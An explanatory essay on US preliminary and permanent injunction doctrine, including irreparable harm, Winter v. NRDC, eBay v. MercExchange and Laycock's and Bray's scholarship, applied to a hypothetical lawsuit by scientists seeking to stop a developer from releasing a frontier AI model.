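# Could a court halt a frontier AI model before it does harm? Irreparable harm and preliminary injunctions in US law

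## What must a plaintiff show before a court will stop something in advance?

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. In most civil lawsuits, a court decides whether the defendant must pay for harm already done, but an injunction can forbid an act before it hurts anyone. That makes it the natural remedy to seek when a technology's worst effects might come all at once, as some people fear with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

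Suppose a developer announces that it will release a frontier model next month. A group of scientists has tried an earlier version and thinks the new one would help an untrained person build a biological weapon. The model has not hurt anyone yet, but the scientists ask a judge to forbid the release. Before the judge considers the science, the scientists need a cause of action, which is the legal wrong on which a lawsuit rests (fear alone is not one), and standing, which is a sufficient stake of their own in the dispute. They must also show that without the order they face irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later court judgment, usually for money, could not put right.

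This last requirement dates from when England had two court systems. The law courts dealt mainly in money, and their judges cared so much about procedure that many claimants left with nothing. According to *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (Boudreaux, 2025), medieval kings grew unhappy with this and, through their chancellor, developed separate courts of chancery. These courts decided cases by equity, which meant fairness, and readily told people what to do. But one of their maxims was that a claimant could not have an injunction if there was an "adequate remedy at law", such as enough money from the law courts. The federal courts merged the two systems in 1938, but American judges still use the old vocabulary.

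"Irreparable" has little to do with size. Some modern courts read it as "significant", which Boudreaux thinks misreads the word. A very large loss can be reparable, as in *Johnson & Johnson v. Samsung Bioepis Co. Ltd* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Johnson & Johnson had settled a patent dispute by letting Samsung Bioepis sell a copy of Stelara, a drug with more than $70 billion in sales. It then accused Samsung of breaking the settlement by sublicensing the copy to a subsidiary of the health conglomerate Cigna. The trial judge thought Johnson & Johnson would probably win. The company's expert warned that Cigna controlled about 23% of the US prescription market and could steer those patients to its own version. The judge still refused an order before trial because Samsung's economist had persuaded her that any loss could be measured, and the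 appeals court agreed with her.

### Three kinds of order and two meanings of irreparable harm

A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. It lasts days or weeks, until both sides can argue about a longer order, and a federal judge can sometimes grant it before the defendant knows of the request. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and lasts until the court decides the case. A court grants a permanent injunction after the plaintiff has won.

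Any order before trial is a strange use of power, because the court restrains a defendant it has not found liable. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, treats this as the central fact about preliminary injunctions. The judge decides quickly, on limited evidence, and may well get the case wrong. But the order is easy to revise. A judge can grant it for a week or a month, then extend or lift it based on what the parties have learned since. The scientists in the example need such an order because a trial would come long after next month.

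Courts use "irreparable harm" in slightly different senses before and after trial, and the term has long caused confusion. Vaughn (1990), in *A Need for Clarity*, complained that a judge could refuse an order for lack of "irreparable injury" and leave the parties unable to tell what had been missing.

After trial, the plaintiff has won and the court is choosing a remedy. Harm is irreparable at this point if money would be a poor substitute for an order. A cheque does not bring back clean air or an extinct species. This can go by the name of the money sense. (Douglas Laycock, a scholar of remedies, argued in 1990 that it hardly ever decides a case after trial.)

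Before trial, irreparable harm has a timing sense, meaning harm that may happen before final judgment and that no later remedy, even a permanent injunction, can undo. Bray's examples include a defendant who knocks down the disputed house or sends a contested Vermeer abroad while the case is still running. Similarly, once a defendant has published a trade secret, a final order forbidding publication is worthless. Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, had already described the preliminary injunction as a "hold in place" order that preserves the court's later options.

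Harm can be irreparable in one sense but not the other. Suppose a company plans to fell an old forest in five years, and the lawsuit will take two. Money cannot replace the forest, so a permanent injunction makes sense if the plaintiff wins. But a preliminary injunction is unnecessary, because the trees will still be standing on the day of judgment. Johnson & Johnson's losses, by contrast, would arrive before trial by its own account, but a later payment could cover them. A plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show harm that will come soon and that nothing in the final judgment, including money, can repair. Boudreaux blames the Supreme Court for blurring this distinction in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), where it listed irreparable injury as a separate item in the test for permanent injunctions as well.

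The scientists can easily show that money would not remedy the harm. A free casebook on H2O, a platform for law-teaching materials, gives danger to life or limb as the common case of damage that money cannot remedy, and a biological attack would endanger many people. Timing is much harder for them, because they have to say what will happen between now and judgment and how likely it is.

### Whales, submarines and the four factors

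The modern federal test comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The US Navy had planned 14 training exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009. Crews would practise finding very quiet diesel-electric submarines with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echo. At least 37 species of marine mammal share those waters. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and several allies sued. They argued that the sonar could permanently deafen the animals and give them decompression sickness, and pointed to mass strandings elsewhere. The Navy replied that nobody had documented a sonar injury to a marine mammal in 40 years of such training in the area. However, the appeals court read the Navy's own forecast as predicting 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances of behaviour.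 The Navy said its estimates were cautious.

The plaintiffs argued that the Navy should have written an environmental impact statement, which the National Environmental Policy Act requires before a federal agency takes any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy had written a shorter assessment, found no significant impact, and started the exercises the same day. A district judge held that the plaintiffs would probably win and that harm to the environment was a "near certainty". She first banned the sonar outright. When the appeals court called that too broad, she allowed it under six restrictions, two of which the Navy challenged. One required crews to shut the sonar off whenever they saw a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in the Navy's own rule. The other required them to cut its power by 75% during "surface ducting", when layers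 of water at different temperatures make submarines harder to find. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld both restrictions, reasoning that plaintiffs with a strong case need to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, set out what a plaintiff must establish to get a preliminary injunction:

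1. The plaintiff will probably win the case.
2. The plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of equities, meaning roughly the hardship to each side, favours the plaintiff.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

Roberts wrote that requiring only a "possibility" of harm was too lenient. A preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing from the plaintiff, and the harm must be likely.

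This holding did not decide the case. The district judge had found near certainty of harm, which meets either standard, and Roberts was unsure whether the wrong wording had affected the result below. He reasoned that the Navy should win on the third and fourth factors even if the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm. He weighed injury to an unknown number of animals that the plaintiffs studied, photographed and watched against the danger of a fleet with badly trained crews facing potential adversaries with at least 300 of these submarines. Senior officers had declared that the two restrictions would ruin realistic training, and the Court deferred to their professional judgment. The President had found the training essential to national security. Roberts added that even a permanent injunction on these lines would be wrong, because the law entitled the plaintiffs to an impact statement at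 most.

Seven justices agreed that the two restrictions could not stand as the district judge had imposed them. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined on this point by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought the lower courts had never properly explained why they disbelieved the Navy's officers. Breyer would still have kept a milder version of the restrictions in force. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice David Souter, would have upheld the order. She argued that the purpose of an impact statement is to make an agency consider the effects of an action before taking it, and the Navy's statement was not due until January 2009, a month after the last exercise.

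In *Winter*, the Court treated the two sides' predictions differently, which is a problem for anyone trying to stop an AI model. The plaintiffs had to show that their harm was likely. The Navy's harm was also a prediction, and the Ninth Circuit had called it "speculative" because the Navy had never trained under the restrictions. Roberts answered that this is almost always so when a plaintiff asks a court to change what a defendant does. The Ninth Circuit had also pointed out that the Navy could return to court if its training suffered. Roberts replied, "By then it may be too late." A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe would want to make the same argument. But the Court deferred to the Navy's forecasts because they were military judgments, and that reasoning doesn't entitle a private developer's executives to the same deference.

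Roberts did, however, think it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A plaintiff's lawyer would surely quote that line, since a new frontier model has no 40-year record. But it probably offers little support. Roberts was discussing a statute meant to make agencies gather information, and he did not say how much less proof a novel activity would require.

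*Winter* also shows how much can depend on a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the justices that it was "the whole ball game", and by the time the Court ruled, in November 2008, the Navy had nearly finished the exercises.

Lower federal courts now start from these four factors. The Third Circuit first considers the chance of winning and irreparable harm, and turns to the other two only if the plaintiff has made the required showing on both. A strong case can offset a weaker showing of harm, but the plaintiff must always show some harm. State courts consider similar factors, as Eric Brooks notes in a 2023 essay on preliminary remedies, but their lists differ. New York's list is the chance of winning, irreparable injury and the balance of equities, with no separate item for the public interest. A New York appeals court repeated this list in *Doering v. Oelsner* in November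 2025, as the blog post *Injunctive Relief* (2025) records. California and Florida have their own versions, and Florida calls the order a temporary injunction.

### Training, hosted deployment and open-weight release

"Stopping a model" could mean any of three orders, and the case for each differs under the timing sense of irreparable harm. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers a computer has learned from data, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. An order against training would prevent the weights from being created. An order against hosted deployment would stop the developer from offering the model as a service while keeping the weights on machines it controls. An order against open-weight release would stop the developer from publishing the weights for anyone to download.

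With a hosted model, a court that refuses a preliminary injunction can still order the developer to withdraw access if the scientists win two years later. That would end the risk from the service, but it would not undo what users had already done with the model. So the scientists would have to identify a harm that is likely to happen before a final order could prevent it.

Publishing the weights is closer to Bray's trade secret. Once strangers have copies, a final order against the developer does not reach them, so the court can no longer grant the remedy it would have given. Proving that the download will lead to a catastrophe is a separate problem, but the release has a date, which the developer may have announced, so the plaintiffs can say precisely when the judge will lose the power to prevent one.

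Training would be harder to stop, because a judge can still forbid the release of a finished model while it is in the developer's own data centre. The plaintiffs would need to show why the court can't wait until then. They might argue that thieves could steal the weights, that the developer could put the model to dangerous use inside the company, or that the model could cause harm during testing, before anyone has decided to release it. People who fear frontier models do make these arguments, and they deserve to be taken seriously. But each one depends on a further prediction, and under *Winter* the plaintiffs must show that the eventual harm is likely.

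If a developer voluntarily promises the court that it will host the model and keep the weights private until judgment, the scientists lose most of their argument about publication and must rely on what they can prove about the hosted service.

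## Does the irreparable-harm rule decide who wins an injunction after trial?

Suppose the scientists fail to stop the release, continue the lawsuit and win two years later. They want a permanent injunction to keep the developer from publishing the weights of its next model. On the traditional view, they must still show that the harm is irreparable, meaning that money could not adequately compensate for it.

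Laycock (1990), in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, argued that judges recite this rule and then decide on other grounds. The argument appeared first in the *Harvard Law Review* and then, at greater length, as a book. After surveying more than 1,400 cases, Laycock concluded that the rule almost never affects results. Judges do refuse permanent injunctions, but their reasons have to do with the defendant or the legal system, and would hold even if money were useless to the plaintiff. (Laycock made an exception for orders before trial, where he thinks the rule does matter.)

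### When is money good enough?

Courts award money for almost every kind of harm, including the loss of a leg or the death of a parent. If damages counted as "adequate" whenever a court could name a figure, hardly anyone would get an injunction.

Laycock found that courts treat money as adequate only if the plaintiff can use it to buy a replacement for the thing itself. A miller whose supplier fails to deliver ordinary wheat can buy the same wheat elsewhere and claim any extra cost from the supplier. A homeowner whose neighbour builds a wall across her garden can't buy that strip of land elsewhere, so her loss is irreparable even though a surveyor could easily value the land.

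Very few losses pass this test. The chapter on irreplaceable losses in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* covers land, personal property and intangible rights, as well as things that a plaintiff could replace only with difficulty and damages that are hard to measure. A plaintiff with a replaceable loss can still get around the rule if the defendant is insolvent or legally immune from paying damages, or if the wrong keeps recurring, so that the plaintiff would have to sue repeatedly. Laycock also counts the harm of living with uncertainty in the meantime. He writes that "damages are never adequate unless the court wants them to be", since any one of these reasons is enough and a judge who wants to grant the injunction can nearly always find one.

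The rule still has some effect. Laycock's own proposal for replacing it treats sales of fungible goods, such as the miller's wheat, separately. But a buyer who can get the same wheat from another seller has little reason to fight for a court order. Laycock's casebook later made a milder claim, quoted in a 2016 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship: "whenever the choice of remedy matters to plaintiff, the rule is satisfied". This is easier to defend than his claim that the rule is dead. On this version, the rule is still good law but excludes only plaintiffs who would have been content with money.

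### What judges weigh instead

If the irreparable-harm rule rarely explains why courts refuse injunctions, they must usually have another reason. Laycock's most important candidate is undue hardship. *The Neglected Defense of Undue Hardship* (Laycock, 2011) describes courts as generally refusing an injunction if the hardship to the defendant of obeying it would be vastly greater than the benefit to the plaintiff. The plaintiff then has to accept damages instead.

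Laycock's main example is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, which New York's highest court decided in 1970. Neighbours of a cement plant near Albany had proved that its dust and vibration were a nuisance. The trial judge put their permanent losses at $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. Under the traditional rule, the neighbours had an excellent claim to an injunction because they were losing the use of their own land. But the court let the plant keep running if the company paid them, because closing it would have been out of all proportion to their injury. Laycock calls the opinion a "doctrinal train wreck" because the court wrote as though the hardship an injunction would cause had never mattered in New York before. In his view, the hardship defence was already well established there, as it was elsewhere.

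The book gives many other reasons why courts refuse injunctions. They are very reluctant to forbid speech in advance, even when money would do little to repair a damaged reputation. They do not order people to perform personal services, so an opera house cannot get an injunction that makes a singer sing. Some orders are impractical because a judge would have to supervise them for years. A court may refuse out of deference to an agency, the executive or another court. Laycock also lists hostility to the plaintiff's case, a reason a judge might not want to admit.

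*Winter*, the sonar case, fits this account well, although it came long after the survey and concerned an order issued before trial. The plaintiffs lost on hardship and deference, two of the reasons on Laycock's list.

Laycock thinks the label a judge uses can do damage even if the result is the same, because it hides the real issue. If the judge's worry is that an order would bankrupt the defendant, the parties should be arguing about what the order would cost and whether a narrower one would do. If the judge writes only that "the plaintiff has an adequate remedy at law," the next litigants can't tell that cost was the problem. Laycock therefore ends the book by proposing that legislatures repeal the rule and replace it with a list of more specific rules, which he provides.

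### What a survey of 1,400 opinions can establish

Laycock (1991) argues that judges recite the irreparable-harm rule and then grant the injunction anyway. If so, we can learn little from the recital about who will win. Reading many opinions is the obvious way to test this claim, and the book's publisher says that it draws on "hundreds of randomly selected cases". The search could have turned up many cases in which judges refused an injunction only because money would have been an adequate remedy. Laycock has a heading for "cases actually applying the rule", but he thinks they are rare.

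Other parts of the argument rest on interpretation. Judges often give several reasons for a decision. When a judge writes that damages are adequate and also that an injunction would ruin the defendant, Laycock treats the ruin as the real reason. He may be right, but another reader could reasonably credit both. The remark that damages are never adequate unless the court wants them to be is also hard to test, because any refusal to grant an injunction can be counted as an example of it.

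A survey of opinions also leaves out disputes that never produced one. Some cases settle. In others, a lawyer tells the client that an injunction is unlikely and asks only for money. If the rule works mostly by discouraging requests, it could matter a great deal and barely show up in the opinions. There is some evidence that legal tests do have this effect. Acri's *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* examined federal patent cases filed from 2000 to 2023 in which someone had moved for an injunction. It found that both requests and grants fell significantly after the Supreme Court made injunctions harder to get in 2006.

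Finally, the survey doesn't show how often plaintiffs win when they sue to halt an AI model. Its cases are about things like land, contracts and civil rights, and the harm was usually under way or plainly threatened.

### How other scholars received it

The early reception of Laycock's book was enthusiastic, at least in the reviews and endorsements that the publisher chose to print. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "breathtaking" and thought she would have to change how she taught contracts. Michael Tigar wrote in *Litigation* that it exploded "a powerful myth", though he notes on his page for the review (Tigar (1991), in *Laycock, The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*) that Laycock had asked him to write it. Not everyone agreed that the rule was dead. Gene Shreve's review in the *Texas Law Review* was titled *The Premature Burial of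 the Irreparable Injury Rule*.

Doug Rendleman, another remedies scholar, thought that Laycock had said too little about the danger injunctions pose to liberty, since a judge can jail someone for disobeying one. One could answer that courts should weigh this danger openly, as Laycock wants. But the danger is still a reason to treat injunctions as exceptional, and it doesn't depend on the history of medieval chancellors. Rendleman later described his disagreement with Laycock as very narrow.

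By 2015 most American remedies scholars had accepted Laycock's view, according to Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*. Some judges had not. Konopka (2016), in *Hey, That's Cheating! The Misuse of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, describes courts applying Minnesota law that used the rule against claims for unjust enrichment, in which a plaintiff asks for a gain the defendant should not keep. These courts reasoned that such a claim is equitable and that a plaintiff who could sue under a statute has an adequate legal remedy. Konopka thinks this is a mistake. If so, it is the kind Laycock warned about, but it also shows that plaintiffs can still lose because of a supposedly dead rule.

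### The Supreme Court revives the rule

The most serious challenge to Laycock came from the Supreme Court, in *eBay v. MercExchange*. A jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patents on methods of selling goods online, and MercExchange asked for a permanent injunction. According to the Federalist Society's *The Misapplication of eBay v. MercExchange, LLC*, the trial judge refused, apparently because the company licensed its patents to others instead of using them itself. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed, applying a "general rule" that patent owners who win get an injunction unless the circumstances are exceptional.

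In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that general rule. A plaintiff who has won must now show four things:

1. The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Remedies at law, such as money, are inadequate to compensate for it.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court called this the traditional test, but scholars of remedies did not recognise the tradition. The first two items are puzzling because lawyers had long used "irreparable injury" and "no adequate remedy at law" as two names for one requirement, and Laycock's book opens by arguing that they are equivalent. A judge who takes the list literally has to find some further meaning for the first item. Boudreaux thinks this is why permanent injunctions in environmental cases have become "hit-or-miss".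 Laycock wrote in 2007, in a passage quoted in IPBiz's *The unintended consequences of eBay* (2017), that the Court had "substantially rearranged the standards", apparently without realising it. He also argued that undue hardship already offered an answer to concerns about "patent trolls", companies that make no products and use the threat of an injunction to extract large payments from those that do.

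In their 2012 article *The Supreme Court's Accidental Revolution?*, Mark Gergen, John Golden and Henry Smith reached a similar conclusion. According to the Election Law Blog's summary, they argued that the Court had changed the test for permanent injunctions, perhaps inadvertently. They were also concerned with how far the change had spread, because lower courts had begun applying a patent ruling to disputes unrelated to patents.

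Copyright is a clear example. Before *eBay*, courts presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases, and defendants almost never rebutted the presumption. Little seemed to change for the first few years after *eBay*. Then in 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that copyright owners must prove all four factors. Samuelson reports that courts have refused injunctions more often since then. Some of these refusals rested on hardship or the public interest, which is consistent with Laycock's argument. Others occurred because the owner offered no persuasive evidence of irreparable harm, and in those cases the rule seems to have decided the outcome.

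Bray counted eleven Supreme Court decisions since 1999, in areas from pensions to immigration, in which the justices insisted on the old distinction between legal and equitable remedies and entrenched the requirement that Laycock had declared dead. They justified this almost entirely by appealing to history. Bray found "tradition" or a related word fourteen times in the eight pages of *eBay*. He concedes that the history is artificial and that the Court has never properly explained why the distinction should survive. Still, he thinks the decisions are reasonable on the whole, because many federal statutes authorise "equitable relief" and judges have to give those words some meaning.

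In later work Bray supplied the justification that he thought the Court had left out. An injunction often needs managing. Someone has to interpret it, check that the defendant obeys, and change it when circumstances change. Judges therefore need powers that they don't need for a simple award of money, such as punishment for contempt, and they need limits to stop plaintiffs from abusing those powers. Bray argues that this justifies keeping injunctions in a separate category. One could accept his argument and still agree with Laycock that the adequacy of money is a poor way to maintain that separation.

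### Counting injunctions after *eBay*

Before 2006, patent owners who won at trial nearly always got a permanent injunction. Seaman (2016), in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*, examined 218 contested decisions from roughly the next seven and a half years and found that trial judges granted an injunction in about 72%. Companies whose main business was asserting patents got one in 16% of cases, compared with about 80% for other patent owners. Owners who competed with the infringer usually got an injunction, and this pattern held after Seaman controlled for the technology and the court.

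So *eBay* changed results, which counts against the view that the wording of the test is irrelevant. It is less clear that the irreparable-harm requirement caused the change. One explanation is that courts apply the requirement literally. A licence fee can fully compensate a company that makes its money from licences, whereas a manufacturer may never win back the customers it loses to an infringer. Laycock's explanation is hardship to defendants, which was Justice Anthony Kennedy's concern when he wrote separately in *eBay* about firms that use injunctions as a bargaining tool. Patent-asserting companies would lose under either explanation, so Seaman's count doesn't show which is right.

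A later study gives grant rates by industry, which IPBiz reproduces.

| Industry | Permanent or preliminary injunctions granted after *eBay* |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 88.9% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 84.2% |
| Biotechnology | 83.3% |
| Computers and electronics | 63.0% |
| Software | 50.0% |
| Medical devices | 46.2% |

Money seems unlikely to be a much better substitute for a medical-device patent than for a drug patent. But taking a device away from surgeons may hurt patients, and a software patent may cover one small feature of a large program, so an injunction could block far more than the infringing feature. These explanations are guesses that the studies don't test, but hardship and the public interest seem to explain at least some of the variation.

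The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, has tended to favour injunctions. *Patent Injunctions on Appeal* (Holte and Seaman, 2017) found that it was highly likely to uphold a trial judge's decision to grant an injunction, and significantly less likely to uphold a refusal. In trade secret cases, *eBay, Permanent Injunctions, and Trade Secrets* (Rowe) found that courts were not necessarily applying the four factors strictly, and that a plaintiff who had been awarded money could still get an injunction.

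"Almost never" now looks too strong for federal intellectual property cases. Some plaintiffs are denied an injunction because they did not prove irreparable harm, and others have stopped asking for one. But these disputes are about commercial losses, which money can most plausibly make up for. The studies give little reason to think that a court would tell someone facing death or serious injury to wait and collect damages.

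### The 2026 Restatement

Laycock has since had a chance to write his view into one of the standard references of American law. As reporters, he and Richard Hasen of UCLA wrote the Restatement on remedies for torts, which the American Law Institute approved on 18 May 2026. Torts are civil wrongs, such as negligence and nuisance, that do not depend on a contract. The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and its Restatements are organised accounts of what courts have decided. They do not bind anyone, but state judges often follow them.

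In the University of Texas School of Law's *Professor Laycock Helps Shape Landmark Torts Restatement* (2026), Laycock says courts often describe injunctions as a subordinate remedy for when damages won't work, "but that is not how courts act". He says the Restatement sets out what courts actually do, and that the American Law Institute has adopted important parts of his work on injunctions.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* reflects this in the order of its sections. In the drafts that members approved between 2023 and 2025, the section on when injunctions are available comes first, followed by separate sections on whether the plaintiff can replace the loss, whether the defendant might be insolvent, undue hardship, and the burden on the court. Only one of the section titles on injunctions contains "irreparable harm", and that section concerns preliminary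 injunctions. The 2011 Restatement on unjust enrichment went further by stating explicitly that a claimant need not show that legal remedies are inadequate.

Laycock helped write the Restatement, so it doesn't independently confirm the survey, but the institute's members, who include many judges, voted for it. A Restatement also can't overrule *eBay* in federal court. A state court hearing a claim under its own tort law has more freedom to follow Laycock, so the choice of court in an AI case could affect which version of the test applies.

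### What this means for a harm that money cannot cure

Once the scientists have won their case, the choice between Laycock and *eBay* may matter less than one would expect. The developer could argue that if someone uses the next model to build a weapon, the victims can sue for damages. That would be a bad argument under either test, because money does not replace the dead, and the claims after a large attack might exceed everything the developer owns, making it an insolvent defendant, which is on Laycock's list.

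But if Laycock is right, the scientists have only removed an obstacle that rarely stops anyone after trial. The judge would still ask how the injunction's burden on the developer and its users compares with the danger it would avert, whether it would forbid protected speech, and whether a court could tell if the developer was obeying. If *eBay* governs, the scientists have met the first two requirements and still have to meet the other two. The severity of the harm counts again when the judge compares hardships, but the judge will also consider how likely the harm is, and an attack that would cause irreparable harm may still be very unlikely.

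## Does the rule decide who wins an injunction before trial?

In his 1991 book, Laycock claimed that the irreparable-harm rule is dead, but he exempted orders before trial, which he covered in 23 of the book's 283 pages.

His reason is the risk of a mistake. After trial, the judge is choosing a remedy for a wrong that the plaintiff has proved. Before trial, the judge doesn't yet know whether there was a wrong, and Laycock writes that "the court is more likely to err". If a court makes a developer shelve a frontier model for two years and the developer then wins, the company has lost those years because of a claim that was never proved. A plaintiff who wants such an order has to show irreparable harm to explain why the court can't wait until it knows more.

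### Harm that cannot wait for the next hearing

Jarosz, Contreras and Vigil (2023) point out in *Preliminary Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* that, before trial, Laycock counts only harm that the court could no longer stop if it waited for the next, fuller hearing. Someone who asks for a temporary restraining order must therefore point to harm in the few days or weeks before the court can hear a motion for a preliminary injunction, while someone who asks for a preliminary injunction can point to harm at any time before final judgment. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, the scientists can ask for a temporary restraining order, but if it plans to publish in three months, they probably need a preliminary injunction.

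The harm must also be more serious before trial than after it. Laycock and Hasen write in their casebook on remedies that the injury must be great enough and irreparable enough "to override the risk of error". This makes irreparability a matter of degree. Laycock distinguishes harm that a court can later repair in kind from harm that it never can, and he grades the second type by how far money would fall short. The homeowner whose neighbour builds a wall across her garden easily satisfies the rule after trial, but she might not before trial, because the court can order the neighbour to knock the wall down later.

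Some scholars have tried to turn this weighing into arithmetic. John Leubsdorf proposed in 1978 that judges should minimise the irreparable loss they expect to cause by guessing wrong, and Judge Richard Posner wrote the idea as a formula in a 1986 opinion. A court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*

where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $30 million without an order, while the defendant would lose $10 million with one. The left side comes to $12 million and the right side to $6 million, so the plaintiff gets the injunction despite a case that will probably fail.

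Someone who fears a catastrophe could make this formula produce almost any answer. If *Hp* is a million deaths, even a plaintiff with a very weak case would win an injunction. (*Winter* prevents this in federal court by requiring the plaintiff to show separately that the harm is likely.) Laycock thought the formula helped show judges how the factors relate, but in a passage that Bray quotes, he objects that each variable stands for a range of possible developments, with a different probability at every point in the range, so no single number could represent it even in theory. The scientists' evidence fits that description well, because a release might lead to no attack, a failed attempt, or thousands of deaths, and experts would disagree about the odds of each. Laycock would have the judge reason in words, asking whether the case is strong or weak and whether the harm is severe or slight.

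### Where Laycock and Bray part ways

Bray agrees with much of this. He cites Laycock's chapter for the principle that a court deciding on a preliminary injunction should consider only harm that a final judgment would not repair, and he gives two reasons for it. Such harm usually begins before judgment, so the court can predict it more confidently than later harm. It is also the only harm relevant to what Bray considers the order's main purpose, keeping the court's later remedies usable. He adds that a defendant can sometimes remove the need for an injunction by posting a "no-injunction bond", a sum set aside to cover the plaintiff's losses. A bond could satisfy a drug company worried about lost sales, but it would do little for someone worried about being poisoned.

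Laycock and Bray differ over how much the strength of the plaintiff's case should count. Laycock weighs it alongside the harms. Bray would give it less weight, because early predictions about who will win are the least reliable part of the analysis and a judge who has announced one tends to stick to it. Bray would require the plaintiff to raise a "serious question" about the defendant's liability. After that, the chance of winning would matter only because it affects how likely the court is to need the remedy it is protecting. This approach would help anyone suing a frontier developer on an untested legal theory, who may struggle to show a likely win but can show that the question is serious.

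Bray also wants judges to issue more orders with an expiry date and to ask the parties for milestones that would justify extending or ending them. A judge following this advice might delay a release for 60 days while outside experts test the model, and then decide again. But Bray warns judges against looking for every possible harm during a lawsuit, and thinks they should do nothing if letting the parties carry on is good enough to protect the court's options.

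Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary hearings are distinctive because the court will be able to reconsider its decision later. He rejects the starting point Laycock and Bray share, that uncertainty sets these hearings apart. He thinks a judge should therefore weigh both the merits of each choice and its option value, meaning how much freedom it leaves for a better decision once more is known. This approach gives less weight to the label "irreparable" and more to which mistake the court could undo.

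Scholars also disagree about how much weight courts give irreparable harm before trial. Laycock wrote in 1991 that it carries real weight. By 2025, Bray saw the four-factor test being reduced to one factor, "the merits", as federal judges used preliminary injunctions to announce early who would win. He considers this a mistake. If he is right about the trend, the irreparable harm rule may be weakening at the one stage where Laycock thought it mattered.

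The trend is easiest to see in lawsuits against governments. Brooks opens with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to suspend a federal rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested for Covid-19. The government said the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, and the challengers said it would cost them billions of dollars they could never recover. The majority concluded that the challengers would probably win and declined to weigh the lives against the costs, saying that was not its role. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy thinks irreparable harm will "seldom be dispositive" in disputes over state laws, and admits to skimming the section on it in most motions because it is so formulaic. The Supreme Court's justices have said that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks one of its statutes, so both sides can usually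 claim irreparable harm.

### How often do motions fail for lack of irreparable harm?

The rule still seems to matter in ordinary lawsuits between companies. Jarosz and colleagues collected all 211 published trial-court rulings from 2013 to 2020 in which the owner of a utility patent (the usual kind, covering how an invention works) asked for a preliminary injunction. Judges granted 59, or 28%. In all 59, the judge found that the owner would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm. Among the refusals, judges found irreparable harm in only 8 of 118.

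A patent owner who fails to prove irreparable harm does not get a preliminary injunction. It is hard to tell how often that failure decides the outcome, because most losing plaintiffs failed on more than one factor. A judge who thinks a patent is probably invalid can easily add a finding that the harm is reparable. But in 18.5% of the refusals in which judges addressed whether the patent owner would probably win, the owner had shown that it would. Judges rarely found irreparable harm when they refused an injunction, so its absence is the most likely reason for most of these refusals.

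In 2020, the Federal Circuit set aside a preliminary injunction that LEGO had obtained against a rival toymaker, ZURU, because LEGO had not proved irreparable harm. Nobody disputed on appeal that LEGO would probably win the case.

Another case in the same article suggests that judges can be much less demanding about irreparable harm. Olaplex, which holds a patent on a method for bleaching hair, sued L'Oréal. The trial judge found irreparable harm but refused an injunction because Olaplex would probably lose. After the appeals court threw out that prediction, the trial court changed its mind about who would win and granted the injunction. It dealt with irreparable harm in one sentence, citing evidence of lost money and damage to reputation. Jarosz and colleagues complain that nobody asked whether a later award of damages could have made up for either.

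Studies since *eBay* have found that patent owners get permanent injunctions after trial 66% to 80% of the time, compared with the 28% before trial. This gap is weak evidence about the harm requirement itself, because the owners who sought injunctions after trial had already won their cases, and many of those who sought them before trial never would.

Environmental cases are closer to the scientists' situation, because the plaintiffs usually fear physical damage that money can't reverse. Sibley and Caulder (2017), in *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions in Challenges Under Environmental Protection Laws*, found 131 federal trial-court rulings after *Winter*. Plaintiffs won 29% of them, almost the same rate as the patent owners. Sibley and Caulder practise at a firm that works for regulated industry, and their search missed decisions that judges announced only from the bench.

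Their appendix lists the reason for each refusal. In the First through Eighth Circuits, which cover most of the eastern and central United States, it records 26 outright refusals, 17 of them in cases where plaintiffs failed to show irreparable harm. That was the only ground in 5 of the 17, and another 5 refusals rested only on the weakness of the plaintiff's case. These numbers are small, and they leave out the Ninth Circuit, which issued 58 of the 131 rulings. Still, the rule seems to affect outcomes. Even environmental plaintiffs, who can argue more plausibly than most that money won't help, sometimes lose only because they haven't shown irreparable harm.

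The Ninth Circuit matters most for AI because it covers California, where the largest developers are based. Its courts use a sliding scale. If the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the plaintiff, the plaintiff can raise "serious questions" about liability instead of showing a likely win, but must still show that irreparable harm is likely. Trial courts in the circuit granted 26% of the environmental motions.

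### Song lyrics

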